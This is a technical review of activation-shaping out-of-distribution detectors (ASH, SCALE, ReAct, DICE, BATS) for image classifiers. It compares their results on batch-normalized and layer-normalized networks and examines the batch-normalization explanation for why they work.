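On the ResNet-50, ASH-B and ASH-S have almost the same averages, but ASH-S has a lower FPR95 on Textures (11.93% against 21.17%) and ASH-B has a lower FPR95 on the two scene collections. On MobileNetV2, both do worse than DICE combined with ReAct. On the DenseNet-101 classifiers, ASH-S has an average FPR95 of 15.05% for CIFAR-10 and 41.40% for CIFAR-100, compared with 20.83% and 49.72% for DICE.

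Djurisic and colleagues wanted to use a single pass through the network for both classification and detection, so they cared about any loss of ID accuracy. The unmodified ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of ImageNet validation images correctly. ASH-P and ASH-S have identical accuracy at each percentile, because multiplying the remaining activations by a common factor rarely changes which class scores highest. Both reach 76.01% at p = 65 and about 65% at p = 99. At p = 90, where 90% of the penultimate activations are removed, accuracy is 74.98%, little more than one point below the unmodified network.

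ASH-B's accuracy, by contrast, is 74.12% at p = 65 and peaks when p is between 80 and 90, because it sets fewer values to the same constant there. At p = 0, it would set all units to their average, so the last layer's inputs would differ between images only in their overall level.

The choice of percentile matters little on the ResNet-50, where the AUROC of ASH-S stays above 93% for every tested p from 70 to 95. But the best setting does not carry over to other networks. On a DenseNet-121, ASH-B reaches 93.34% at p = 90 but only 87.35% at p = 65, slightly below the energy score's 87.66%. On VGG-16, ASH-B reaches 92.19% at p = 65, while ASH-S at p = 90 reaches 88.91%, barely above the energy score's 88.17%.

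### The cutoff, the layer and the exponential

Unlike ReAct, which uses one cap for all images, ASH computes a new cutoff for each image and needs no training data. When Djurisic and colleagues gave ASH-S a single cutoff computed over the training set, its AUROC at p = 90 fell from 95.12% to 87.75%. A likely reason is that a fixed cutoff makes r depend on the overall level of the activations. An image with weak activations then has few units above the cutoff, so Q_p is small and r is large. The images with the weakest activations, many of them OOD, would get the largest multipliers.

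The choice of layer at which to apply ASH matters even more. Djurisic and colleagues also placed ASH inside the ResNet-50, just before the last ReLU of each stage, with p = 90 throughout.

| Placement | Version | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | ASH-P | 93.55 | 59.46 | 28.57 |
| Second stage | ASH-P | 70.45 | 81.45 | 62.78 |
| Third stage | ASH-P | 63.38 | 85.83 | 75.36 |
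| Third stage | ASH-S | 98.51 | 41.39 | 5.21 |
| Fourth stage | ASH-S | 34.69 | 92.11 | 75.83 |
| After pooling | ASH-S | 22.80 | 95.12 | 74.98 |

In the third stage, pruning lowers accuracy by less than a point, but adding the multiplier makes accuracy collapse. The later layers include BatchNorm, whose frozen statistics were fitted during training to activations of ordinary size, so a large multiplier probably pushes their inputs far outside the usual range. After the fourth stage, only a ReLU, pooling and the last layer remain, and the multiplier just scales the outputs of the ReLU and pooling by the same factor. Values before a ReLU can also be negative, which makes r less reliable at these earlier positions.

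If ASH-S multiplies the surviving activations by r instead of exp(r), its AUROC is 92.31%, almost three points lower. Since r · Q_p = Q, this linear scaling only restores the image's total activation from before pruning. Exponential scaling raises the total above that value, and by a larger factor for images with a larger r.

### SCALE's multiplier and the predicted class

SCALE computes its logits as

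f = exp(r) · Wh + b

The factor exp(r) is positive and the same for every class, so it can't change the order of the classes in Wh. It doesn't multiply the biases, however, so scaling Wh by at least 2.72 reduces their relative influence. Two classes can therefore swap places if one has a slightly higher value in Wh but the biases had put the other ahead. Kim and colleagues state that the prediction stays the same if the biases are zero, whereas Xu and colleagues say that unchanged accuracy is guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. In practice, the effect of such swaps seems negligible. Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.18% on ImageNet both with and without SCALE, and 75.51% with ASH-S.

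Scaling also simplifies the energy score. As the multiplier grows, the gaps between logits grow with it, and classes other than the top one contribute less to the score. Kim and colleagues prove this for zero bias and check it on real networks. On the ResNet-50, the largest logit makes up 97.6% of the energy score for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images before scaling, and at least 99.9% for both afterwards. If ℓ is the largest unscaled logit and the biases are small, SCALE's score is therefore close to exp(r) · ℓ. Taking logarithms, which preserves the ranking of images, gives

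log S(x) ≈ r + log ℓ

SCALE thus adds r, a measure of shape, to the logarithm of the usual evidence for the predicted class. In the ten-unit example, the ID vector's r is higher by 0.75, which has the same effect as making its largest logit 2.12 times as high. A linear multiplier would give a factor of only 2/1.25 = 1.6. The exponential gives shape more weight, which may be why it works better than a linear multiplier in ASH-S.

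Unlike SCALE, temperature scaling divides the logits of every image by the same constant, which is fitted on held-out ID data so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Two images with the same logits therefore get the same score at any temperature, whereas SCALE separates them if their activations are distributed differently. In the OpenOOD comparison by Xu and colleagues, temperature scaling reaches an AUROC of 77.14% on near-OOD and 87.56% on far-OOD images, compared with 81.36% and 96.53% for SCALE.

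### The argument for scaling and against pruning

Djurisic and colleagues conjectured that ASH works because large networks produce redundant features and pruning cleans them up. They ended their paper with a call for explanations, and Xu and colleagues responded with a statistical model that resembles ReAct's.

The model has two assumptions. Within an image, the penultimate activations are independent draws from one rectified Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ before the ReLU. And the ratio γ = μ/σ is higher for ID images than for OOD images. From these, Xu and colleagues derive that at some percentiles the highest activations hold a smaller share of the total for ID images:

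Q_p/Q (ID) < Q_p/Q (OOD)

In the model, the expected share depends only on p and γ:

Q_p/Q = (1 − p) · (γ + C) / (γ · Φ(γ) + φ(γ))

Here φ and Φ have the same meaning as in ReAct's model. C is the average of standard normal draws above the p-th percentile, which is 1.55 at p = 85%. If γ is 1 for ID images and 0.5 for OOD images, the top 15% of activations make up 35% of the total for ID and 44% for OOD. The scaling ratios are then 2.83 for ID and 2.26 for OOD, and the multipliers are 16.9 for ID and 9.6 for OOD.

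The published proof of this inequality relies on two rough approximations. It drops the term φ(γ) as negligible, although at γ = 0.5 that term is slightly larger than the one it keeps. It also uses an expansion that is accurate only when C is small compared with γ, while the theorem requires C to be large. Neither approximation is necessary, because differentiating the formula above shows that the share falls as γ rises whenever the cutoff is above zero. Within the model, the inequality therefore holds at every percentile above the share of zero activations, which is 31% for γ = 0.5.

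If logits are proportional to the sum of the activations, pruning lowers ID scores towards OOD scores, while scaling moves the two further apart. Pruning removes a fraction 1 − Q_p/Q of the sum, and scaling multiplies the activations by a factor that grows with Q/Q_p. Both the fraction and the factor are larger for ID images. The ten-unit example shows both effects.

The assumptions are not equally well supported. Xu and colleagues tested the Gaussian shape with a chi-square test and found average p-values between 0.08 and 0.30 on ImageNet and the five OOD sets. These are above the usual 0.05 threshold, which means only that the test detected no clear departure from a Gaussian. The condition on μ/σ is more doubtful, since Guglielmo and Masana found it failed in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups.

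Xu and colleagues also use the model to explain why SCALE's AUROC rises up to p = 85 and then declines. Their more convincing explanation for the decline is that only about a hundred units are left to estimate Q_p at the 95th percentile, so r becomes noisy. They also write that C falls at high percentiles, but by their definition it keeps rising, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th, and the model predicts that the gap in r keeps widening.

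Measurements only partly support the claim about pruning. In the plots by Xu and colleagues, pruning alone lowers AUROC steadily as p rises. But Djurisic and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points over the energy score for ASH-P at p = 60 on the ResNet-50, and Guglielmo and Masana also measured a gain on OpenOOD, from 84.03% to 85.44%. The model may fail to predict this benefit because it includes only the sum of the activations, not the weights. Small activations still affect the logits through the weights, and if their contributions are erratic on OOD images, removing them should help for the same reason that DICE's mask does.

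### Whether ReAct and ASH contradict each other

ReAct is based on the idea that very high activations are a sign of trouble, whereas ASH keeps only those activations and removes the rest. Both improve detection on the same ResNet-50, which seems hard to explain if the reasoning behind either method is correct.

The ratio r resolves much of the conflict between ReAct, which cuts off large activations, and ASH-S and SCALE, which keep them. Kim and colleagues point out that r is low when the total is concentrated in a few large units, and they link this to the peaks that the ReAct paper reports on OOD images. When ASH-S or SCALE keeps such a peak, the peak lowers r and so reduces the multiplier for the whole vector. In the ten-unit example, ReAct's cap lowers the OOD vector's sum more than the ID vector's, and SCALE raises the ID vector's sum more than the OOD vector's, so both methods lower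 the OOD sum relative to the ID sum.

Other results from Djurisic and colleagues fit this account. At p = 90, ASH-B and the linear version of ASH-S keep the same units and the same total activation. They differ only in that ASH-B makes the remaining activations equal. ASH-B has the higher AUROC, 94.24% against 92.31%, so flattening peaks helps even after pruning. Combining ReAct with ASH-S gives 94.27%, which is better than ReAct alone but slightly worse than ASH-S alone. If the two methods used unrelated signals, their gains should add up.

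The ratio can't explain why ASH-P, which keeps the largest activations without rescaling them, still beats the energy score. It also can't explain the results of ASH-RAND, a variant in which Djurisic and colleagues replaced each surviving activation with a random number between 0 and 10. With p = 65, ASH-RAND reached an AUROC of 90.80%, above both the energy score and ASH-P, and the classifier still got 72.16% of ID images right. The random values carry no information about the image, so the detector can use only which units survived, and the choice of units must itself be informative. A plausible reason is that on a familiar image many of the strongest units have positive weights to the same class, whereas on an unfamiliar one they support different classes.

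Guglielmo and Masana tested more directly whether high activations are the problem. They sorted each image's activations by size and compared them, rank by rank, with the average for ID images. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, unlike on the CIFAR-10 network, the highest activations of OOD images were above the ID average and the lower-ranked ones were below it, which gives OOD images a smaller r. The energy score's AUROC on ImageNet rose by 2.01 points when they lowered only the activations above the ID average, by 2.17 when they raised only those below it, and by 2.86 when they did both. High values are therefore only part of what distinguishes OOD activations on this network, and ReAct's cap corrects only that part.

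### SCALE's gains over ASH-S

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on OpenOOD with a ResNet-50. They used p = 85 for both ASH-S and SCALE after checking that value on the validation set. The table gives AUROC.

| Test set | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 72.08 | 73.02 | 74.72 | 77.35 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.70 | 81.73 | 84.54 | 85.37 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 90.63 | 96.34 | 97.72 | 98.02 |
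| Textures (far) | 88.70 | 92.79 | 97.87 | 97.63 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 89.06 | 91.87 | 93.82 | 93.95 |
| Near-OOD average | 75.89 | 77.38 | 79.63 | 81.36 |
| Far-OOD average | 89.47 | 93.67 | 96.47 | 96.53 |

The SCALE paper reports that SCALE improves on ASH-S by 1.73 points on near-OOD images and 0.26 points on far-OOD images. In the paper's own averages, the near-OOD gap is the same, but the far-OOD gap is only 0.06 points. So SCALE's advantage is almost entirely on near-OOD images, and most of it comes from SSB-Hard. ASH-S is slightly better on Textures.

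Other groups find a similar gap on this network. Averaged over all five sets, Kim and colleagues measured 90.24% for SCALE and 89.53% for ASH-S, and Guglielmo and Masana report 90.42% and 89.68%. Keeping the small activations therefore seems to help a little with the multiplier, even though removing them helps a little without it. Both methods gain around six points over the energy score, so most of the improvement comes from their shared multiplier.

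Xu and colleagues also built the multiplier into training. Their method, ISH (intermediate tensor shaping), trains an already trained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs (passes over the training data). The network computes its predictions as usual, but when ISH updates the last layer's weights, it multiplies each image's activations by that image's exp(r). Images with a high ratio r, which Xu and colleagues regard as the most typical of the training data, therefore have more influence on the weights. With SCALE as the detector, training with ISH raises near-OOD AUROC from 81.36% to 84.01%. Ten more epochs of ordinary training raise it to 82.67%, so about half of the gain comes from ISH itself. On far-OOD images, the ordinary epochs lower AUROC slightly, from 96.53% to 96.24%, while ISH raises it to 96.79%.

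## How well do the methods work on vision transformers and other layer-normalized networks?

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SCALE's AUROC is nine points above that of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). None of the methods described so far comes close to that gain on layer-normalized networks, and ASH-S usually does much worse than chance on them. Kim and colleagues measured average MSP AUROCs of 81.21% on the ResNet-50 and between 79.33% and 83.81% on six layer-normalized networks, so weaker classifiers don't explain the poor results.

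### Three comparisons from 2026

The evidence comes mainly from three papers, each of which proposes a new method and compares it with older ones. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) chooses SCALE's percentile separately for each image. Guglielmo and Masana replace an image's sorted activations with an average ID profile, and Kim and colleagues change how SCALE computes its ratio. The table lists their ImageNet set-ups.

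| | Regmi (January) | Guglielmo and Masana (April) | Kim and colleagues (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-normalized networks | ViT-B/16, Swin-B | ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-T, ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16, Swin-B, SwinV2-B, ConvNeXt-B, DeiT3-B, BEiTv2-B |
| Batch-normalized networks | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50, RegNet-Y-16, DenseNet-201, EfficientNetV2-L | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B1 |
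| OOD test sets | OpenOOD's five, ImageNet-O, Places | OpenOOD's five | OpenOOD's five |
| Weights | PyTorch | torchvision (PyTorch's image library) | torchvision, otherwise timm (another model library) |

T and B stand for the tiny and base sizes of a network. SwinV2 is a later version of Swin. DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B are vision transformers with the same size and 16-pixel patches as ViT-B/16, but they are trained differently.

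Kim and colleagues used only weights trained on the standard thousand-class ImageNet. SSB-Hard's categories come from ImageNet-21K, so pretraining on that dataset might already have exposed a network to the categories that are supposed to be unfamiliar.

Regmi's averages are hard to compare with the others because they include extra test sets, especially ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 had assigned to ImageNet classes with high confidence, so that network does especially poorly on it. Regmi reports an average near-OOD AUROC for the MSP of 60.21% on the ResNet-50 and 68.62% on ViT-B/16. If his results on SSB-Hard and NINCO match those of Kim and colleagues, the MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-O must be about 28% for the ResNet-50 and 59% for the ViT. His averages are therefore better suited to comparing methods on the same network than to comparing networks.

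All three groups tuned hyperparameters for individual networks. Regmi fixed most of AdaSCALE's settings on a ResNet-50 and then adjusted its percentile range for each network. Kim and colleagues chose every method's setting by AUROC on OpenOOD's validation images. They tried seven percentiles from 65 to 95 for ASH-S and SCALE, but only 90, 95 and 99 for ReAct. A failure in their results therefore can't be explained by the reuse of a ResNet's percentile, although a wider search might have found a better setting.

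### ASH-S and SCALE on six networks

The October comparison covers the largest number of layer-normalized networks. The table gives its AUROC results, averaged over OpenOOD's five test sets. The table also includes the largest logit used directly as a score, which helps interpret the energy score and SCALE.

| Network | MSP | Largest logit | Energy | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
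| ResNet-50 (reference) | 81.21 | 84.00 | 83.71 | 86.92 | 89.53 | 90.24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.62 | 77.08 | 72.05 | 78.71 | 22.89 | 68.31 |
| Swin-B | 79.33 | 72.15 | 64.20 | 81.47 | 23.63 | 63.58 |
| SwinV2-B | 81.75 | 78.12 | 72.82 | 84.87 | 20.41 | 51.24 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.33 | 73.80 | 57.63 | 80.10 | 26.60 | 64.32 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.01 | 81.49 | 77.71 | 74.73 | 52.26 | 80.49 |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.81 | 81.51 | 78.72 | 84.94 | 20.13 | 66.84 |

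ASH-S's AUROC is between 20% and 27% on five of the six networks and close to chance on DeiT3-B. One of those five, ConvNeXt-B, is a convolutional network, so the failure isn't specific to transformers.

On the ResNet-50, ASH-S does best on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, with an AUROC of 97.70%. On the five networks with inverted rankings, it does worst on iNaturalist, with AUROCs from 4.49% on ConvNeXt-B to 15.22% on Swin-B. Its AUROCs on SSB-Hard, one of the near-OOD sets, are less extreme on these networks, between 30% and 36%. Flipping the sign of the score would give average AUROCs between 73.40% and 79.87%, still below the MSP on each of the five networks.

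The validation procedure picked the 65th percentile for ASH-S on every layer-normalized network except ConvNeXt-B. That was the lowest value searched, and so the least pruning allowed. A wider search would probably have reduced the damage, but mainly by disabling the method. At the 0th percentile, ASH-S prunes nothing, r equals 1 and every image gets the same multiplier of 2.72. Images would then be ranked almost as they are by the largest logit, which reaches 77.08% on ViT-B/16.

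SCALE fails less severely. Its AUROC is below the energy score's on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, SwinV2-B and BEiTv2-B, though by only 0.62 points on Swin-B. Regmi found SCALE ahead on Swin-B, by 1.7 points on near-OOD and 2.8 on far-OOD images, so the two methods are best counted as tied on that network.

SCALE beats the energy score by 6.69 points on ConvNeXt-B and 2.78 on DeiT3-B, but these gains probably don't come from the ratio r. A large multiplier makes the energy score nearly proportional to the largest logit, as the ResNet-50 results showed. If SCALE gave every image the same large multiplier, it would rank images by their largest logit alone. That ranking has a higher AUROC than SCALE on all six networks, by 1.0 point on DeiT3-B, 9.5 on ConvNeXt-B and 26.9 on SwinV2-B, but its AUROC is 6.2 points lower on the ResNet-50. The comparison is approximate because r has no lower bound when activations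 can be negative, so some multipliers may be small. But it suggests that varying the multiplier between images, as SCALE is designed to do, makes detection worse on all six networks.

DeiT3-B is an exception to the pattern in nearly every column. SCALE does better on it than on any other layer-normalized network, ASH-S falls only to chance, and ReAct has its worst result. DeiT3-B and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same architecture, so their different training is a likely reason. Each comparison uses only one set of weights per network, which makes it hard to tell how much of any result is due to the architecture.

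### Why the energy score is a weak baseline here

The energy score is better than the MSP on the ResNet-50 but worse on all six layer-normalized networks, with gaps ranging from 5.1 points on BEiTv2-B to 22.7 on ConvNeXt-B. On Textures, the energy score's AUROC for ConvNeXt-B is 49.12%, no better than guessing, while the MSP's is 72.53%.

The relation between the two scores shows how this can happen. With ℓ as the largest logit:

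S(x) = ℓ − log MSP

The second term, −log MSP, works against detection because a less confident prediction has a lower MSP, which raises the energy score. The energy score therefore detects OOD images only if the largest logit falls enough on them to outweigh this increase.

| Image | Largest logit | MSP | −log MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 9.11 |
| OOD | 8 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 9.20 |

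In this invented example, the largest logit and the MSP both rank the two images correctly, but the energy score reverses their order. The numbers are plausible for a thousand classes, with the other 999 logits around −0.1 for the ID image and around 1.9 for the OOD image.

The results of Kim and colleagues fit this account. On each of the six networks, the largest logit does worse than the MSP, and the energy score does worse still. The energy score is worse than the largest logit by 0.3 points on the ResNet-50, by between 2.8 and 8.0 points on five of the other networks, and by 16.2 points on ConvNeXt-B.

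This relation doesn't explain why the largest logit separates ID from OOD images less well on these networks. The final LayerNorm may contribute because it removes the overall size of its input. Training methods that discourage very confident predictions may also contribute, and the comparisons don't distinguish between the two effects.

### ReAct's gain depends on the comparison

ReAct has a higher AUROC than the energy score on five of the six layer-normalized networks, and its gain on each of the five is larger than on the ResNet-50. Compared with the energy score, then, ReAct seems to work better without batch normalization than with it, but it looks mediocre compared with the MSP. The table shows the change from each baseline to ReAct in the October comparison, in percentage points. A positive change is good for AUROC and bad for FPR95.

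| Network | AUROC, from energy | AUROC, from MSP | FPR95, from energy | FPR95, from MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +3.21 | +5.71 | −14.19 | −17.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | +6.66 | −1.91 | −0.02 | +4.82 |
| Swin-B | +17.27 | +2.14 | −8.35 | +1.99 |
| SwinV2-B | +12.05 | +3.12 | −9.36 | −3.42 |
| ConvNeXt-B | +22.47 | −0.23 | −12.06 | +12.20 |
| DeiT3-B | −2.98 | −8.28 | +7.17 | +21.14 |
| BEiTv2-B | +6.22 | +1.13 | −4.54 | −1.93 |

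The problem is clearest on ConvNeXt-B, where ReAct gains 22.47 points over the energy score but still just matches the MSP. Most of that gain only makes up for the energy score's shortfall against the MSP.

Comparing ReAct with the energy score shows the effect of the cap, which helps on most layer-normalized networks. The cap does more than offset the −log MSP term, since ReAct also beats the largest logit on the same five networks by 1.6 to 9.3 points. For deciding whether to use ReAct, the better comparison is with the MSP, which needs no cap and no training data. ReAct is worth using over the MSP on SwinV2-B and perhaps on BEiTv2-B, where both metrics improve. On Swin-B, AUROC improves but FPR95 gets slightly worse.

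Whether ReAct outperforms the MSP also depends on the type of OOD image. On SSB-Hard, ReAct has a lower AUROC than the MSP on all six networks, but on Textures it has a higher AUROC on every network except DeiT3-B. On the ResNet-50, ReAct has a higher AUROC than the MSP even on SSB-Hard.

The cap makes the energy score worse only on DeiT3-B. The search selected the 95th percentile for that network. Not capping would have been better, but the search didn't include that option. For the other five networks, it selected the 90th percentile, the lowest available, so a lower cap might have improved those results.

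The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. In the October comparison, ReAct raises AUROC on ViT-B/16 by 6.66 points over the energy score but leaves FPR95 almost unchanged at 70.81%. Guglielmo and Masana report that ReAct lowers FPR95 from 88.48% to 66.15% on the same network, although their AUROCs for both scores are within half a point of the October ones. They probably count OOD images as positive, as OpenOOD does. If so, ReAct accepts about as many OOD images as the energy score when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, but it rejects far fewer ID images when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images.

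Regmi's results support the same interpretation of ReAct and suggest that a better cap exists. His comparison includes BFAct, an earlier generalization of ReAct's clipping. The table gives AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-B, near | Swin-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.21 | 84.06 | 68.62 | 84.62 | 69.82 | 82.02 |
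| Energy | 64.52 | 88.09 | 59.19 | 76.34 | 59.79 | 63.99 |
| ReAct | 68.81 | 92.98 | 68.35 | 83.65 | 73.26 | 84.77 |
| BFAct | 68.88 | 93.01 | 70.66 | 85.77 | 75.28 | 88.47 |
| ASH | 71.33 | 94.43 | 53.20 | 52.16 | 47.58 | 43.20 |
| SCALE | 74.20 | 95.39 | 56.18 | 72.32 | 61.47 | 66.77 |

ReAct again scores slightly below the MSP on ViT-B/16 and beats it by about three points on Swin-B. BFAct performs almost the same as ReAct on the ResNet-50 but better on both transformers, where it also beats the MSP. Limiting high activations can therefore help on layer-normalized networks, though the benefit is smaller than on the ResNet-50.

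### DICE and the versions of ASH

The October comparison leaves out DICE and two of the three versions of ASH. Guglielmo and Masana tested all of them, and the table gives their AUROC over OpenOOD's five test sets.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.03 | 72.35 | 69.36 | 59.36 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 79.12 | 77.87 | 80.85 |
| DICE | 83.80 | 75.53 | 57.78 | 58.10 |
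| ASH-P | 85.44 | 22.32 | 31.68 | 16.89 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 52.57 | 31.01 | 65.33 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 22.68 | 32.59 | 26.86 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 68.64 | 60.10 | 65.22 |

This table and the October comparison both include ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, and their results on these two models agree to within two points for every method. Both groups used torchvision weights, so the agreement is good evidence that neither made an implementation mistake, but little evidence of how the methods would do on a ViT-B/16 trained differently.

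DICE's results vary by network. It scores 3.18 points above the energy score on ViT-B/16, 11.58 points below it on ConvNeXt-T, and about the same on ConvNeXt-B. On ViT-B/16, it is still about five points below the 80.62% that Kim and colleagues measured for the MSP. Activations with mixed signs can distort DICE's ranking of the weights, but that alone doesn't predict which of these networks DICE will do worse on.

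SCALE's results also differ between the two sizes of ConvNeXt. It is 9.26 points worse than the energy score on the tiny network but 5.86 points better on the base one, partly because the energy score itself is ten points worse on the base network.

ASH-P, which prunes without rescaling, lowers the energy score's AUROC on ViT-B/16 from 72.35% to 22.32%, almost the same as with ASH-S. Pruning alone is therefore enough to make ASH collapse. SCALE, which rescales without pruning, stays above chance on all three layer-normalized networks.

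VRA, another method in the October comparison, caps high activations as ReAct does and also sets every activation below a lower cutoff to zero. Kim and colleagues placed that cutoff at the 50th percentile or higher, so VRA removes at least half of the activations on typical ID data.

| Network | ReAct | VRA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.92 | 87.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.71 | 41.40 |
| Swin-B | 81.47 | 71.80 |
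| SwinV2-B | 84.87 | 77.49 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.10 | 69.10 |
| DeiT3-B | 74.73 | 41.36 |
| BEiTv2-B | 84.94 | 38.95 |

Removing the low activations doesn't lower AUROC on the ResNet-50, where the low values are zeros and small positive numbers. On the other networks, the low values include the negative ones, and removing them lowers AUROC by between 7 and 46 points. The two methods sometimes use different upper cutoffs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the drop on ViT-B/16, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B is much too large for the difference in cutoffs to be the likely explanation.

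### Two results for ASH on ViT-B/16

Regmi's AUROCs of 53.20% and 52.16% for ASH on ViT-B/16 seem to contradict the other two groups' measurements of about 23% for ASH-S. His different test sets can't explain the 30-point gap, because the energy score, ReAct and SCALE, averaged over his seven sets, are only two to three points below the values that Guglielmo and Masana report.

A better explanation is that the studies used different versions of ASH. Regmi's results table lists the method only as "ASH", with an average of 52.6% over the seven sets. Guglielmo and Masana measured 52.57% for ASH-B on the same network. The test sets differ, so the close match must be partly luck, but it strongly suggests that Regmi ran ASH-B. On Swin-B, his values of 47.58% and 43.20% are also well above the 23.63% that Kim and colleagues measured for ASH-S.

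On ViT-B/16, ASH-B is close to chance at separating ID from OOD images, whereas ASH-S separates them fairly well but in the wrong direction, tending to score OOD images as more in-distribution. On ConvNeXt-B, ASH-B beats the energy score by six points but is still about 15 points below the MSP. On ConvNeXt-T, its scores are as badly inverted as those of ASH-S.

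## Is batch normalization the reason the methods work on ResNets?

Activation shaping works best on networks that use batch normalization, and most of the networks on which ASH and SCALE collapse don't use it. Sun and colleagues suggested a causal link when they introduced ReAct, arguing that batch normalization's frozen statistics fit ID data but not OOD data, and that this mismatch pushes some activations abnormally high.

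### One unit under frozen statistics

For example, a unit's values before BatchNorm might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on ID images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on a set of OOD images. The unit's learned scale γ is 0.4 and its learned shift β is 0.2. The table gives BatchNorm's output for four images, ignoring the tiny constant ε.

| Image | Value before BatchNorm | Output with frozen ID statistics | Output with the OOD collection's own statistics |
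|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID | 1 | 0.2 | – |
| Strong ID | 1.5 | 0.6 | – |
| Typical OOD | 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Strong OOD | 4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

For the typical OOD image, the frozen statistics give an output of 0.4 · (3 − 1)/0.5 + 0.2 = 1.8, nine times the typical ID output. With the OOD collection's own statistics, the unit's output would look the same as it does on ID images.

Another unit might respond unusually weakly to the same OOD images. If its mean were −1 instead of 3, frozen BatchNorm would return −1.4, which the ReLU would turn into 0. This unit's activation would fall by only 0.2, while the first unit's rises by 1.6. An equal mix of upward and downward shifts would therefore give OOD activations the long right tail that ReAct's statistical model assumes.

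The example also shows a weakness in the hypothesis. With its statistics frozen, BatchNorm computes 0.8x − 0.6 for this unit on every image. A layer without normalization could compute the same thing with different weights, and engineers often merge BatchNorm into the preceding layer this way to speed up a trained network. So frozen BatchNorm fails to remove the gap between a mean of 1 and a mean of 3, as would any layer that doesn't renormalize its input, but it doesn't create the gap. BatchNorm might still be responsible indirectly, by changing which weights the network learns. But if the missing renormalization is the whole problem, networks that use no activation statistics should have the same peaks.

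### The oracle test

Sun and colleagues tested their idea by estimating BatchNorm's mean and variance on a batch of OOD images and using those values whenever the network processed OOD images. They called this detector an oracle because it needs information that a real detector lacks. The table gives AUROC on the ImageNet ResNet-50.

| Test set | Energy | ReAct | Energy with OOD statistics (oracle) |
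|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places365 | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |

The SUN and Places columns in the paper's oracle results appear to be swapped, because the energy and ReAct figures under each heading match those for the other dataset in the main results. The table above uses the column labels from the main results and assumes that the oracle figures were swapped along with the energy and ReAct figures.

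The new statistics make detection nearly perfect on three of the four sets. They also remove the peaks, so the average activation is almost constant across units, as it is for ID images. ReAct achieves between 56% and 70% of the oracle's gain on each set, although it processes one image at a time and uses no OOD batch.

The disappearance of the peaks is weaker evidence than it seems. When BatchNorm uses a batch's own statistics, every unit has mean β and standard deviation γ over that batch, whatever the images show. ID images give the same means and standard deviations because the training statistics fit them. The two profiles must therefore be similar almost by construction. (The match isn't exact in a ResNet, which adds the input of each block to BatchNorm's output before the ReLU.)

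The rise in AUROC isn't guaranteed in this way, but it has a serious confound. The oracle passes ID images through the original network and OOD images through an altered one, so it needs each image's ID or OOD label before scoring it. Any alteration that lowers OOD scores will raise AUROC, whether or not it corrects a mismatch.

New statistics might also lower those scores simply because the images in a batch are alike. The iNaturalist test images all show plants, from about a hundred species. Units that respond to leaves or petals will have a high average over such a batch, and subtracting that average removes much of what the network would use to match the images to a class. The same could happen to ID images. A batch of ImageNet photographs of a single dog breed also has different averages from the full training set, and renormalizing it would remove features that identify the breed. If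 the energy scores of those dogs fell as far as those of the plants, the oracle's success would be weak evidence of anything specific to OOD images. The test didn't include this control or a batch that mixes ID and OOD images.

The narrow content of the OOD datasets may also explain part of the original observation. The ID averages cover a thousand classes, so no one kind of content dominates them, while each OOD average covers a fairly uniform set of images. Some units would then have high averages even if no single image had an unusually high activation. This can't be the full explanation for the ResNet-50, where Guglielmo and Masana found that the highest activations within single images were also higher for OOD images than for ID images.

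However, Guglielmo and Masana found the opposite on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet). These classifiers also use BatchNorm with frozen statistics, so frozen statistics don't reliably produce abnormally high activations. Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the pattern depends more on the model than on the dataset.

The Textures result also casts doubt on batch normalization as the reason the methods work. The oracle reaches an AUROC of 91.43% on this set, while Xu and colleagues measured 97.87% for ASH-S with a ResNet-50 that kept its frozen statistics. The oracle, which Sun and colleagues describe as an upper bound for ReAct, is therefore not an upper bound for activation shaping in general. Even a perfect correction of the statistics would leave most of the remaining errors on Textures, and ASH-S removes many of them by other means.

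### BATS

One method uses the frozen statistics to decide which activations are unusual. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, introduced BATS, short for Batch Normalization Assisted Typical Set Estimation. It relies on the fact that BatchNorm gives each unit a mean of β and a standard deviation of γ on the training data. Values far from β are rare in training, so the classifier has had little chance to learn what they mean. BATS therefore keeps BatchNorm's output y for each unit within

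β − λγ ≤ y ≤ β + λγ

and moves any value outside this range to the nearer limit. The parameter λ sets the width of the range. The network already stores β and γ, so BATS needs no training images to find the limits.

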